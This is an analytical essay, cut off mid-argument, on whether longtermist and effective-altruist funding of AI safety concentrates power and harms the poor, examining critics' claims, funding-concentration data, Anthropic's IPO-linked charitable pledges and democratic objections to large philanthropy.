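# Does longtermist funding of AI risk concentrate power and worsen inequality?

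## What do the critics say?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and time can do the most good. Its ideas go back to a 1972 argument by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer that a person who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives in distant countries, because distance makes no moral difference. According to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, an explainer from the news agency AFP, the movement took shape in the late 2000s. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which compares charities by their results. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give at least a tenth of their income to fight global poverty. Mosquito nets against malaria are still the movement's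 standard example of a good donation.

Longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, developed within this movement. Longtermists worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, and many of them think AI is its largest source. They expect transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) and fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. AI safety is the research and policy field that works mainly on severe harm from advanced AI. AI ethics, a separate field, works mainly on present harms such as bias, surveillance and labour exploitation, and several of the best-known critics come from that field.

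### From the size of the future to AI

The longtermist argument assumes that people who live later matter as much as people alive now, and that there could be a great many of them. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) point out in *The case for strong longtermism* that humanity has over 200,000 years left if it lasts as long as a typical mammal species, and perhaps a billion before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. The effects of most of what anyone does today will fade over such spans, but extinction would be permanent because nobody would remain to undo it. So even a tiny cut in the probability of extinction has a very large expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability.

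The philosopher Émile Torres, a former visiting scholar at one of the field's research centres, is now a fierce critic of it. Torres's essay *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021) quotes an example in which Greaves and MacAskill suppose that "only" 10^14 people are still to come. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10^-8, would then be as good as saving 10^6, or a million, lives.

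The longtermist case for prioritizing AI rests on an empirical judgment about risk. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent machines at one in ten and from climate change at one in a thousand. Those odds give AI a hundred times the weight of climate change, before considering how much a given sum of money could reduce either risk.

Critics of longtermism tend to target its stronger form. The weaker form holds only that the long-run future is a key priority, and someone can accept that and still give most of their money to malaria nets. Greaves and MacAskill defend the stronger claim that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today. Thornley, in his *Summary* of their paper, adds that on their account much of what people prioritise would change if this view spread. In *Focus Attention on Accountability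 for AI*, a position paper from the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) define longtermism itself as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions.

AI risk could also be a priority without counting future people. If Ord's one-in-ten catastrophe killed everyone alive, the expected toll would be about 800 million of today's eight billion people. Refuting longtermism is therefore not enough to refute the case for the spending, which also depends on uncertain probabilities. Loi and colleagues object that expected-value reasoning works best with observed frequencies, as with coin flips, whereas the odds of an AI catastrophe come from polling experts about something unprecedented. Estimates of what money can do are even more uncertain. By Torres's account, Greaves and MacAskill reckon that each $100 spent on making superintelligence safe is worth a trillion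 lives, if 10^24 more people could exist. That implies that $100 lowers the risk by about one part in a trillion, and it's hard to imagine an observation that would confirm or refute such a figure.

The Economist, in a leader that Hindustan Times carried as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, credits longtermists with repeatedly foreseeing how fast AI would progress, and notes that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios from years-old effective-altruist blogs. This record is a reason to take the one-in-ten seriously, but it is little evidence for or against the $100.

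### The six claims

Critics often bring their charge in one piece: longtermist money concentrates power and worsens inequality. It contains at least six claims.

1. A few donors supply most of the money. The names that recur are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who are the main funders of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), and Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype.
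2. Their control is undemocratic. Nobody elected these donors, and most of the people whom their choices affect have no say in which risks come first.
3. The priority harms the poor, because money that goes to AI safety could have gone to medicine or mosquito nets.
4. The money helped build the AI companies. The Economist's leader writer holds that effective altruists helped start OpenAI and Anthropic so that people who understood the dangers would control the technology, and that the added competition probably sped it up.
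5. The money steers and narrows research. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, puts this as a parody: a country neglects the engineers who study drones hitting passenger jets, and pays new graduates and hobbyists to study superintelligent dogs that sprout thumbs and fly drones into people.
6. The money buys policy, and the policies themselves centralise power.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Even if one couple supplies most of the money, the poor lose out only if the couple would otherwise have given more to them, and research narrows only if the grants change what people study. If a licensing law for large AI models would leave control with a few firms and one agency, it would do so even if a million small donors had campaigned for it, so one half of the last claim can be true without the other. The claims also need different kinds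 of evidence. Financial accounts can show who pays, but whether paying gives anyone a right to decide is a question for political philosophy. The claims about the poor and about the companies depend on what would have happened without the money.

Sources appear to differ on whether effective altruism gives more to AI or to global health. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants at roughly $840 million, with nearly $490 million going to long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health has for many years received "much more money than AI". Both claims could be true, because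 Jacobin's figures cover one grantmaker in one year, while Robinson seems to mean the whole movement over many years.

The allegation that funders have bought AI policy rests on thin evidence. The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION*, from autumn 2026, accuses a network of EA-funded groups of planning a public campaign for a government-mandated slowdown of AI. It traces who funded whom, who once worked where and who has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015. These ties show that people know each other and share funders, but they don't establish a plan, and 1,300 employees of American AI laboratories signed the open letter at the centre of the story.

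### How the charge grew

Torres's 2021 essay set out much of what later critics repeat. It opens with a remark by Tallinn that climate change is not an existential risk unless there is runaway warming. Torres considers the cynical explanation that Tallinn, with an estimated $900 million, has little to fear from climate change, but prefers a philosophical one. If what matters most is whether humanity fulfils its potential, then a disaster from which it recovers counts for little, however many people die. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "existential risk", had described the worst wars and plagues in history as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres argues that rich people like this doctrine because it lets them worry little about poverty or global warming that isn't runaway, and believe they are better people for it.

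The essay's most damaging evidence is a passage from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral dissertation. Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more. The passage matters more because he later oversaw tens of millions of dollars in funding for Bostrom's institute. But the dissertation is evidence of what the theory permits, and grant records would be needed to show whether donors moved money away from poor countries for that reason.

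In the same year Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, objected that a small and unrepresentative group was defining the risks for everyone. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the movement's most visible donor and an early investor in Anthropic, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. Critics took the case as proof that longtermism is dangerous, but it is better evidence of the danger of depending on one donor. According to The New Republic, Bankman-Fried all but admitted that his altruism was a cover for seeking wealth and power. If so, we can learn little from his case about how longtermism affects people who believe it. In 2023 the philosopher Alice Crary argued that longtermism draws attention away from the economic structures behind present harms.

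The most ambitious version of this criticism is a 2024 paper by Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The acronym covers transhumanism (the wish to enhance human beings with technology), extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly any intellectual task. According to the summary on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, Gebru and Torres argue that much of the motive descends from the Anglo-American eugenics movement, and that the results harm marginalised groups and centralise power.

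Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes how the critics argue. They draw on the writings of leading figures, press investigations of who funded whom, and histories of eugenics. They find shared ancestry, overlapping membership and a common belief that AGI will bring either utopia or doom. They argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can say what it is for. Companies build such systems anyway, they say, and the harm falls hardest on marginalised people. In their view, presenting AGI as a safety problem lets these companies call themselves safety organisations and escape blame for harm they have already done.

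How longtermist funding affects power matters far more here than where the ideas behind it came from. An idea with eugenicist origins can still be right or wrong about a risk, and those origins don't show who gained from a grant. The "TESCREAL" bundle is also very broad. Gebru and Torres count Moskovitz and Tallinn among its billionaires, along with Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, and credit the whole group with tens of billions of dollars. Andreessen wrote a manifesto for unrestrained technology, so a total that combines his money with that of people who fund AI safety can't measure what longtermist giving does. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative at all. Torres answers that people who urge caution and people who want to move fast envision more or less the same future, which may be true, though the two groups are currently fighting each other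 over policy.

AlgorithmWatch's 2025 paper is a more careful criticism, and it leaves out eugenics. Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously. They object to longtermism's method because large numbers of future lives are easy to put into a calculation but human dignity is not, so the calculation looks neutral while it favours one side. They suspect that longtermists also neglect dangers with long causal chains, such as human rights violations that erode democracy until states can no longer cooperate against a catastrophe. To their credit, they admit that this suspicion needs empirical research. They are less convincing when they argue that longtermism suits companies because the risks it focuses on don't threaten profits. OpenAI must have lost some money when it scrapped the release of its latest model in September 2026 after the model looked too dangerous in testing.

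The charge had reached national politics by September 2026, when the Trump administration attacked effective altruism by name, as Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Singer answered in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that donors have sent more than $2.6 billion to the charities GiveWell recommends, and that GiveWell expects this to save over 340,000 lives. From the left, Torres (2026) warned in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that Anthropic's sale of shares to the public would bring the movement billions more.

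Critics on the left disagree, however, about where the movement went wrong. The writer in The New Republic blames its founding idea, that good deeds should be ranked by their return. Anyone who ranks them this way must compare a $10,000-a-week job programme for former prisoners with bed nets that could save as many as eight children a week for the same sum, and the writer argues that such habits lead to a chosen elite and centralised wealth. In Jacobin, Jacob Davis finds the case for the nets hard to dispute, but objects that the movement has drifted away from them toward fellowships and conferences for its own members.

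### Who objects to what

Egalitarian critics, who object to who gains and who loses, would be pleased if Moskovitz and Tuna moved their whole AI budget to malaria nets. Davis is the clearest example. Torres and Gebru belong in this group too, although they would also want AI companies to stop trying to build AGI.

The democratic critic would still object, because the same two people would be deciding whom to help, without a mandate from anybody. Cremer and Kemp make this objection, and AlgorithmWatch partly shares it when it asks for inclusive governance. The worry extends beyond the left. In a leader, The Economist recalls Lenin's confidence that Marxist intellectuals knew the workers' interests better than the workers did, and finds it alarming that plenty of effective altruists in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with AI.

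Critics inside the field share the funders' fear of an AI takeover, so they would see moving the money to bed nets as a disaster. They think funders are spending it on the wrong work. Davis reports in Jacobin that many effective altruists complain that technical safety research often makes AI systems more capable, as with training models on human feedback. These critics want different AI grants, and perhaps different people choosing them.

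The fourth kind of critic wants faster AI and would be relieved if longtermists stopped funding work on AI risk. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, has likened the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He also urges the president to regulate AI lightly, and his firm holds stakes in many AI start-ups, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. That interest doesn't make him wrong. But Sacks objects to slowing AI down, so a broader set of donors would not satisfy him, even though his phrase sounds like the democratic complaint about unelected donors.

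## How much of the money comes from a few donors?

Hardly anyone paid for work on AI risk before 2015. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* describes a small group of private donors around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose lead donor was the investor Peter Thiel. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute. A year later Holden Karnofsky started an AI-risk programme at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. It quickly became the field's main grantmaker and had made $330 million in grants by 2023.

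Coefficient's yearly spending on technical safety research rose from about $6.6 million in 2016 to a peak of $81.7 million in 2021. The rise was uneven, with a single $30 million grant to OpenAI making up most of the 2017 total. Even recent figures are uncertain, since Coefficient's grants database shows about $28 million for technical safety in 2024 while the organisation reports about $50 million.

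The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn backs, is the other large private funder. It has given $144 million in all, including $5.5 million in 2020, $42.3 million in 2023 and $34.9 million in 2025. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund pledged about $160 million at its launch in 2022, but its named AI safety grants came to only $18.7 million before FTX collapsed. Some recipients had to return the money.

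Governments began funding work on AI risk in 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute accounts for about $159 million, and ARIA, a British agency for speculative research, accounts for another $74 million. Canada has contributed $36.5 million, and the United States, Australia and the European Union have contributed smaller sums.

A donor's share of AI safety grants is larger than its share of all AI safety spending, because gr totals leave out other money. The biggest gap is the AI companies' own spending. Their joint AI Safety Fund has given $9.2 million, which is probably tiny beside what they pay their own safety researchers, but there is no good dollar figure for that. In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power, but it disbanded the team a year later. Venture investors have also put about $268 million into start-ups that sell AI safety or security, though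 they expect a return.

### Did governments overtake the donors?

Most of these figures come from a public dataset released in July 2026, which covers 2005 to June 2026. It lists 323 events, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations, each with a year, an actor, a research direction, a source and a confidence rating. The funding entries draw on funders' announcements, grant databases and tax filings. Its compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly than early ones, so some of the apparent growth comes from better record-keeping.

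The dataset contains 79 itemised grants worth $763.6 million, though a single entry can be a whole year of giving by the Survival and Flourishing Fund or the whole budget of a government programme. Coefficient's itemised grants add up to $176.8 million, but its published yearly totals add up to about $304.5 million through 2024, presumably because the itemised list misses many of its grants. Adding the two numbers would count the same dollars twice.

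The compiler concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That looks right for new money in 2023, when Britain announced £100 million (about $125 million), compared with about $46 million from Open Philanthropy and $42 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But it is wrong for the running total, since the itemised grants include $415 million from philanthropists and $339 million from governments.

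But three quarters of the government total, about $255 million, comes from the announced budgets of Canada, Australia and ARIA's programme, along with Britain's £100 million, rather than from grants. The dataset enters Canada's five-year budget and Australia's four-year budget as lump sums, so it can overstate what governments have spent so far. The British figure may be too low, because Britain's institute now has a budget of about £50 million a year and may already have spent more than the original sum.

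The governments' lead may also have been brief. Jacobin's figure of nearly $490 million for 2025, most of it for AI safety, implies that Coefficient gave the field at least $245 million that year. The dataset's yearly totals for Coefficient stop at 2024, so they don't include this money. If Jacobin is right, Coefficient probably outspent all the governments together in 2025.

### One donor's share

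*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, estimates that Coefficient has directed about $336 million to AI safety since 2017, "roughly 30 to 40 percent" of all tracked funding. These figures imply a total of $840 million to $1.1 billion. The essay later gives the same $336 million as Coefficient's spending on all causes since 2011. That must be a mistake, because AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that the organisation has given more than $8 billion since 2014.

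The dataset allows a check. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares of everyone in a market:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 for a single funder and 0.1 for ten funders who give equal amounts. Dividing 1 by the index therefore gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration.

Coefficient's itemised grants are 23.1 percent of the $763.6 million, which adds 0.231², or 0.054, to the index. Britain's institute adds 0.043, the Survival and Flourishing Fund adds 0.036, and the other 17 funders together add 0.017, for a total of 0.150. The table repeats the calculation without government money, and then with Coefficient's yearly totals in place of its itemised grants.

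| What counts | Total | Coefficient's share | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itemised grants, with governments | $764M | 23% | 0.150 | 6.7 |
| Itemised grants, without governments | $425M | 42% | 0.301 | 3.3 |
| Coefficient's yearly totals, with governments | $891M | 34% | 0.187 | 5.3 |
| Coefficient's yearly totals, without governments | $552M | 55% | 0.379 | 2.6 |

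For comparison, under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market counts as highly concentrated above 0.18. Only the top row is below that threshold. The estimate of 30 to 40 percent fits the third row well, so it is compatible with a large rise in government money.

The rows that include governments are more useful to a taxpayer who wants to know who pays for AI safety. An independent researcher looking for a grant will get a more accurate picture from the rows without governments, because much of a government institute's budget pays its own staff. In those rows, Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together supply between 76 and 81 percent of the money.

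The answer also depends on what counts as one funder. ARIA and the AI Security Institute, counted together as the British state, supply 31 percent of the itemised money, more than Coefficient does.

Grants missing from the dataset could raise or lower Coefficient's share. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* credits Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, with directing $198 million toward reducing AI risk, but the dataset includes only $9 million from it. If none of the other $189 million is already in the dataset, Coefficient's share in the bottom row falls from 55 to 41 percent. Adding $245 million for Coefficient's 2025 grants raises it to 56 percent. These figures are rough because some of Longview's money may overlap with other funders' grants, but half seems a fair estimate of Moskovitz and Tuna's share of the private money.

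The largest donors would account for a smaller share of the money if the field were defined more widely. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, launched Humanity AI, a five-year programme on issues such as democracy, education and labour. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025), they plan to spend $500 million, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund has given to AI safety in total. That money is for AI ethics, and the table includes none of it.

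Individual organisations can depend on one donor far more than the field as a whole does. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that the Center for AI Safety got nearly half of its operating revenue in 2022 and 2023 from Open Philanthropy. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems, had received about $25 million in total from the same donor. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, and it lived on its reserves. The drop may be due more to timing than to a donor losing interest, since American charities often book a multi-year grant as revenue in its first year. Still, few organisations with a broad base of donors would see their revenue fall so far in one year. METR, which tests AI models before their release, has looked for donors outside the usual network.

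### More donors, same grantmakers?

Coefficient has itself published a post arguing that the field needs more funders. In November 2025 it split its work into 13 funds for causes such as AI safety, global health and animal welfare, and opened them to other donors. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, reports in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that Coefficient invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Coefficient had raised over $300 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna in the preceding few years, but that money was for global health and wellbeing, so it is little evidence of who pays for Coefficient's AI grants.

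Even if the new funds attract other donors to AI safety, Coefficient's staff will still choose the grants, so the Herfindahl index would fall only if it counted donors rather than decision-makers. Concentration among decision-makers is considerable. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites a review that found only a few dozen grantmakers working on AI safety worldwide. It also cites a Coefficient job advertisement for someone who would direct more than $30 million in their first year.

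### The money promised from Anthropic

All these sums are small next to what people at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have promised to give away. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion.

Anthropic itself has promised 5 percent of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes the fund as a new entity within Anthropic that might donate to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted in October that shareholders still had to approve the plan and that Anthropic hadn't disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. The fund's first announced commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers,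 a subject that has little to do with an AI takeover.

The fund could grow, because Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the shares each time the company's value rises by half over the listing price, starting at $124.50 a share. The price reached $125 in overnight trading in early December, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic to Join Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026), but a brief overnight price may not trigger the transfer.

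About half of Anthropic's employees have also made pledges, to charities of their choice. The company adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee donates, and one for each that a newer employee donates. According to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting, Anthropic's S-1 (the document a company files with the American regulator before listing) sets aside more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. Other shareholders bear the cost. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company records the donations as a large non-cash expense.

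The seven founders have separately promised 80 percent of their equity. AsiaOne values this at $112 billion at the listing price.

Anthropic's shares closed at $121.04 on 3 December, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start*. The next table values all of these promises at that price.

| Promise | Value at $121.04 | Who chooses the recipients | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
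| Public Benefit Fund | $103B | Overseers whom Anthropic had not named in October | A company commitment of about 847 million shares |
| Employees' pledges | $29B | Each employee | Employees still have to carry them out |
| Company match | $68B | Follows the employee's donation | The company has reserved shares, but owes them only when employees give |
| Founders' pledges | $163B | The seven founders | A public promise that names no recipients |

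The total is about $363 billion, or about 22 percent of Anthropic's market value. This is close to the "roughly 20 per cent" of shares that Anthropic says it and its staff have dedicated to the public good, although the founders' pledges may partly overlap with the matching programme.

### Why $156 billion is not a donation

Most headlines carried TechCrunch's estimate of $156 billion. It consists of $80 billion for the fund, $23 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion in matching shares, and it leaves out the founders' separate pledges. TechCrunch multiplied the number of shares by a price of about $95. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, points out that nobody had yet given any of this money away.

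At the 3 December price, the same shares were worth about $199 billion (156 × 121.04 ÷ 95). CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the stock had fallen to $73.85 eight days earlier, which made them worth about $121 billion. The supposed donation therefore grew by nearly $80 billion although no grants were made. The value of the founders' pledges has also changed with the company's valuation, over a longer period. In early 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer put the pledges at $37.8 billion.

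The promises still have value, but many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and selling shares on this scale all at once would drive the price down. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

It may also be hard to find out where the money goes. An American private foundation must publish its grants and pay out about 5 percent of its assets each year. A donor-advised fund, an account at a charity through which a donor recommends grants, has no such payout rule, and the charity doesn't have to reveal which donor recommended which grant. Anthropic works with providers of these accounts, so employees could donate billions to them years before a working charity receives the money. As a listed company, Anthropic must tell investors what its Public Benefit Fund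 costs them, but that disclosure may not name the recipients.

Anthropic compares its fund to the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that kept a stake of about 26 percent in OpenAI, then worth around $130 billion, when the company restructured in October 2025. The foundation said then that it would spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI. It appoints OpenAI's directors, so on paper it controls the company. Anthropic's fund is part of the company, and the company's board decides whether the fund gets more shares. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the two companies' listings to create the largest charitable organisations in the world.

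### A small field with large donors

Faisal notes that $156 billion is about a quarter of what Americans gave to charity in 2025, which implies a total of around $620 billion. The dataset's itemised grants for AI safety add up to $764 million over two decades, or about 0.12% of that one year's giving. Anthropic raised $93.5 billion from investors in its listing, over 120 times as much as those grants.

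If only a tenth of the employees' pledges and matching shares went to AI safety, the field would receive nearly $10 billion, about 13 times the total funding in the dataset. This could easily happen, since TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to organisations linked to effective altruism and AI safety. But some will surely go elsewhere. AsiaOne reports that at least one founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children.

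Anthropic has 5,300 employees, and if half of them choose their own charities, the field will have far more large donors than it does now. But many may take advice from the same few places, and Transformer expects Coefficient and Longview to be among them. The employees also control only about 27 percent of what Anthropic's people have promised, including the matching shares. The Public Benefit Fund accounts for 28 percent and the seven founders for 45 percent. All of this money depends on Anthropic's share price. If the price collapsed, thousands of donors would have less to give at once, much as the FTX Future Fund's grantees lost their funding together in 2022.

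## Is it undemocratic for a few donors to decide which risks come first?

Letting a few donors decide is undemocratic by the definition Halstead (2016) gives in *High Stakes Instrumentalism*, where a procedure is democratic only if it gives every member of the group an equal opportunity to influence the decision. Moskovitz and Tuna supply about half of the private money for AI safety, so the process that sets priorities for this money falls far short of that standard. But a $20 gift to the local library also falls short, since the donor alone decides where the $20 goes. Critics therefore need to show that large donors do something wrong when they decide alone, and that these donors owe other people a share in the decision.

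### The case against large philanthropy

The political theorist Theodore Lechterman bases his case on what he calls democratic sovereignty. Saunders-Hastings, in *Critical Dialogue*, an exchange in which she and Lechterman review each other's books, describes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Citizens should settle matters of basic justice together, through public institutions.
2. A rich donor who provides an essential public good settles such a matter privately.
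3. So the donor takes a decision that belongs to the citizens, even if the donor decides well.

Lechterman would keep philanthropy and even subsidise it for goods that justice doesn't require, presumably including opera houses. But protection from violent death is one of the most basic requirements of justice, so on his account preventing an AI takeover is a job for governments.

Saunders-Hastings doubts that the argument applies to real democracies. It assumes that governments respond to citizens better than donors do, but powerful economic interests have captured many governments. AI risk is also unusual because, until 2023, donors had almost no public programme to override. Lechterman replies that donors who stand in for a government inherit some of its democratic duties. They should let the people they affect contribute to and oversee their decisions, and treat the arrangement as temporary.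 That seems right, and it makes the donors' position harder to defend now than in 2016, when Open Philanthropy could fairly say that hardly anyone else would pay.

Saunders-Hastings and Reich, in *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle*, start from a different premise:

1. Everyone whom a decision affects should be able to have a voice in it.
2. A large foundation's decisions affect many people who have no voice in them.
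3. So the foundation should give them one.

The premise that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is too strong without some restriction. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that a woman's choice of husband affects every man who hopes to marry her, but none of them should get a vote. Most theorists therefore apply the principle only to political institutions. If everyone has an equal say over the laws that govern what rich people may do with their money, everyone already has an indirect say over philanthropy. Saunders-Hastings and Reich accept that this might be enough in a just world. But they argue that in the actual world, many people have almost no influence over the rules that distribute wealth and power between countries, so part of the duty to include them passes to private donors.

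Their example is Botswana, where the Gates Foundation launched an HIV/AIDS programme in 2000. By 2005 deaths from AIDS had fallen significantly, but deaths in pregnancy and child deaths had risen. Critics suspected that the programme's higher salaries had drawn doctors out of primary care. The director of the Global Fund, a partner of the foundation, conceded that there might be a "distorting effect" but said that the Global Fund didn't exist to pay for local health. Saunders-Hastings and Reich think the foundation's work probably does far more good than harm, but they object that the funders decided for themselves which effects to take responsibility for.

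A grantmaker who counts only reductions in existential risk could make the same mistake. But an AI takeover would affect everyone alive, and no foundation can consult eight billion people about a grant. The principle gives more practical guidance when a decision has identifiable losers, such as the patients in Botswana's clinics.

Their other argument is about paternalism, which they define broadly as influencing people in a way that expresses doubt that those people can choose well for themselves. They imagine rich parents who set up a trust for their adult children. It pays out at 18, 30 and 45, perhaps only for education, housing or childcare. The children can refuse the money and are better off if they accept it, but the conditions are still insulting. A philanthropist who claims to act for other people's good but keeps control over what counts as their good insults them in a similar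 way. A company that harms bystanders for profit avoids this particular insult because it doesn't claim to know what is best for them.

This argument works well against a donor who gives poor families goats when they would rather have cash. It is less convincing against AI safety grants. Most research on preventing an AI takeover is like inspecting a bridge, which involves no judgment about how drivers run their lives. Grantees have a better complaint if a funder treats them as subcontractors for its own plan. In any case, Saunders-Hastings and Reich concede that their argument allows donors wide discretion over where to give. It restricts how donors treat the people they help, so it doesn't settle whether Moskovitz and Tuna should put AI before malaria.

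*Why Not Effective Altruism?* (Chappell 2023) replies to critics of billionaire philanthropy that as long as billionaires exist, we should prefer that they spend their money in ways that help others effectively. Someone can believe this and still campaign for a more equal economy. If private giving did more harm than good, the best advice to a billionaire might be to send the money to the US Treasury, and Chappell doubts that many critics believe that. The philosopher Chiara Cordelli argues that billionaires may have no moral right to spend illegitimate fortunes as they please. Chappell answers that if she is right, they have even more reason to give where it does the most good instead of following a whim.

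The democratic critic is comparing donors who give well and keep control over where the money goes with donors who give the same money but share that control. Chappell's argument doesn't help with that comparison, because it shows only that giving well is better than giving badly. In a footnote, he also sets aside how dependence on a few billionaires might distort the movement's organisations.

### The case against longtermist giving

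Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp aim their criticism at the ideas that guide the donors. In a chapter that follows their 2021 paper of the same name, Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, describe a "techno-utopian approach" that dominates the study of existential risk. It combines strong longtermism with transhumanism and with total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total amount of well-being, including by creating more happy people. Their argument can be put like this:

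1. Nobody can say which outcomes are existential catastrophes, or how much risk is acceptable, without judging which futures are worth having.
2. A small group now makes these judgments, and its values differ from most people's.
3. Nobody knows for certain which values are right, so it is dangerous to let such a group judge for everyone.
4. So many more people should take part.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk supports the claim that value judgments are unavoidable. It covers extinction but also any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. If humanity lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology, that would count as an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone, though few people would put the two in the same category.

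The evidence that the group is unusual is more mixed. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 percent of whom were men. That survey is old, and many of its respondents may never have worked on existential risk. The field's location and funding are stronger evidence. Its main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich people provide a disproportionate share of its money. Cremer and Kemp admit that an unrepresentative view may still be correct.

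A defender of the donors can answer that people can oppose an AI takeover without relying on Bostrom's definition, since nearly everyone wants to live. This is a good answer if reducing the risk requires little sacrifice, but values matter much more once the sacrifice is serious.

Suppose that a pause would delay advanced AI by a year, and that this AI would have prevented a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths. The pause would then result in 6 million more deaths. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, the pause is still worthwhile if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 6 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 1 in 1,300. If we add the 10^14 future people from Greaves and MacAskill's example, the threshold falls to 6 million ÷ 10^14, or about 1 in 17 million. The figures are only illustrative, but counting future people lowers the threshold by a factor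 of 12,500. A donor who counts them this way should fund pauses that most voters could reasonably refuse.

Cremer and Kemp (2021) proposed that researchers separate the question of how a catastrophe could happen from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. They also proposed that researchers use newer methods of risk assessment, bring in people with different views, and submit their policy recommendations to democratic judgment. The separation would be fairly easy, since a researcher can estimate the chance that a war kills a billion people without any opinion about posthumans. But a funder with money for only one of two dangers would still have to compare how bad they are, so the separation alone wouldn't remove value judgments from grantmaking.

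In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Alice Crary makes a more radical objection:

1. Existing economic institutions cause much of the world's suffering, and they also produced the donors' fortunes.
2. Longtermists judge actions from an abstract, impartial standpoint that hides injustices with a long history, so they leave these institutions unquestioned.
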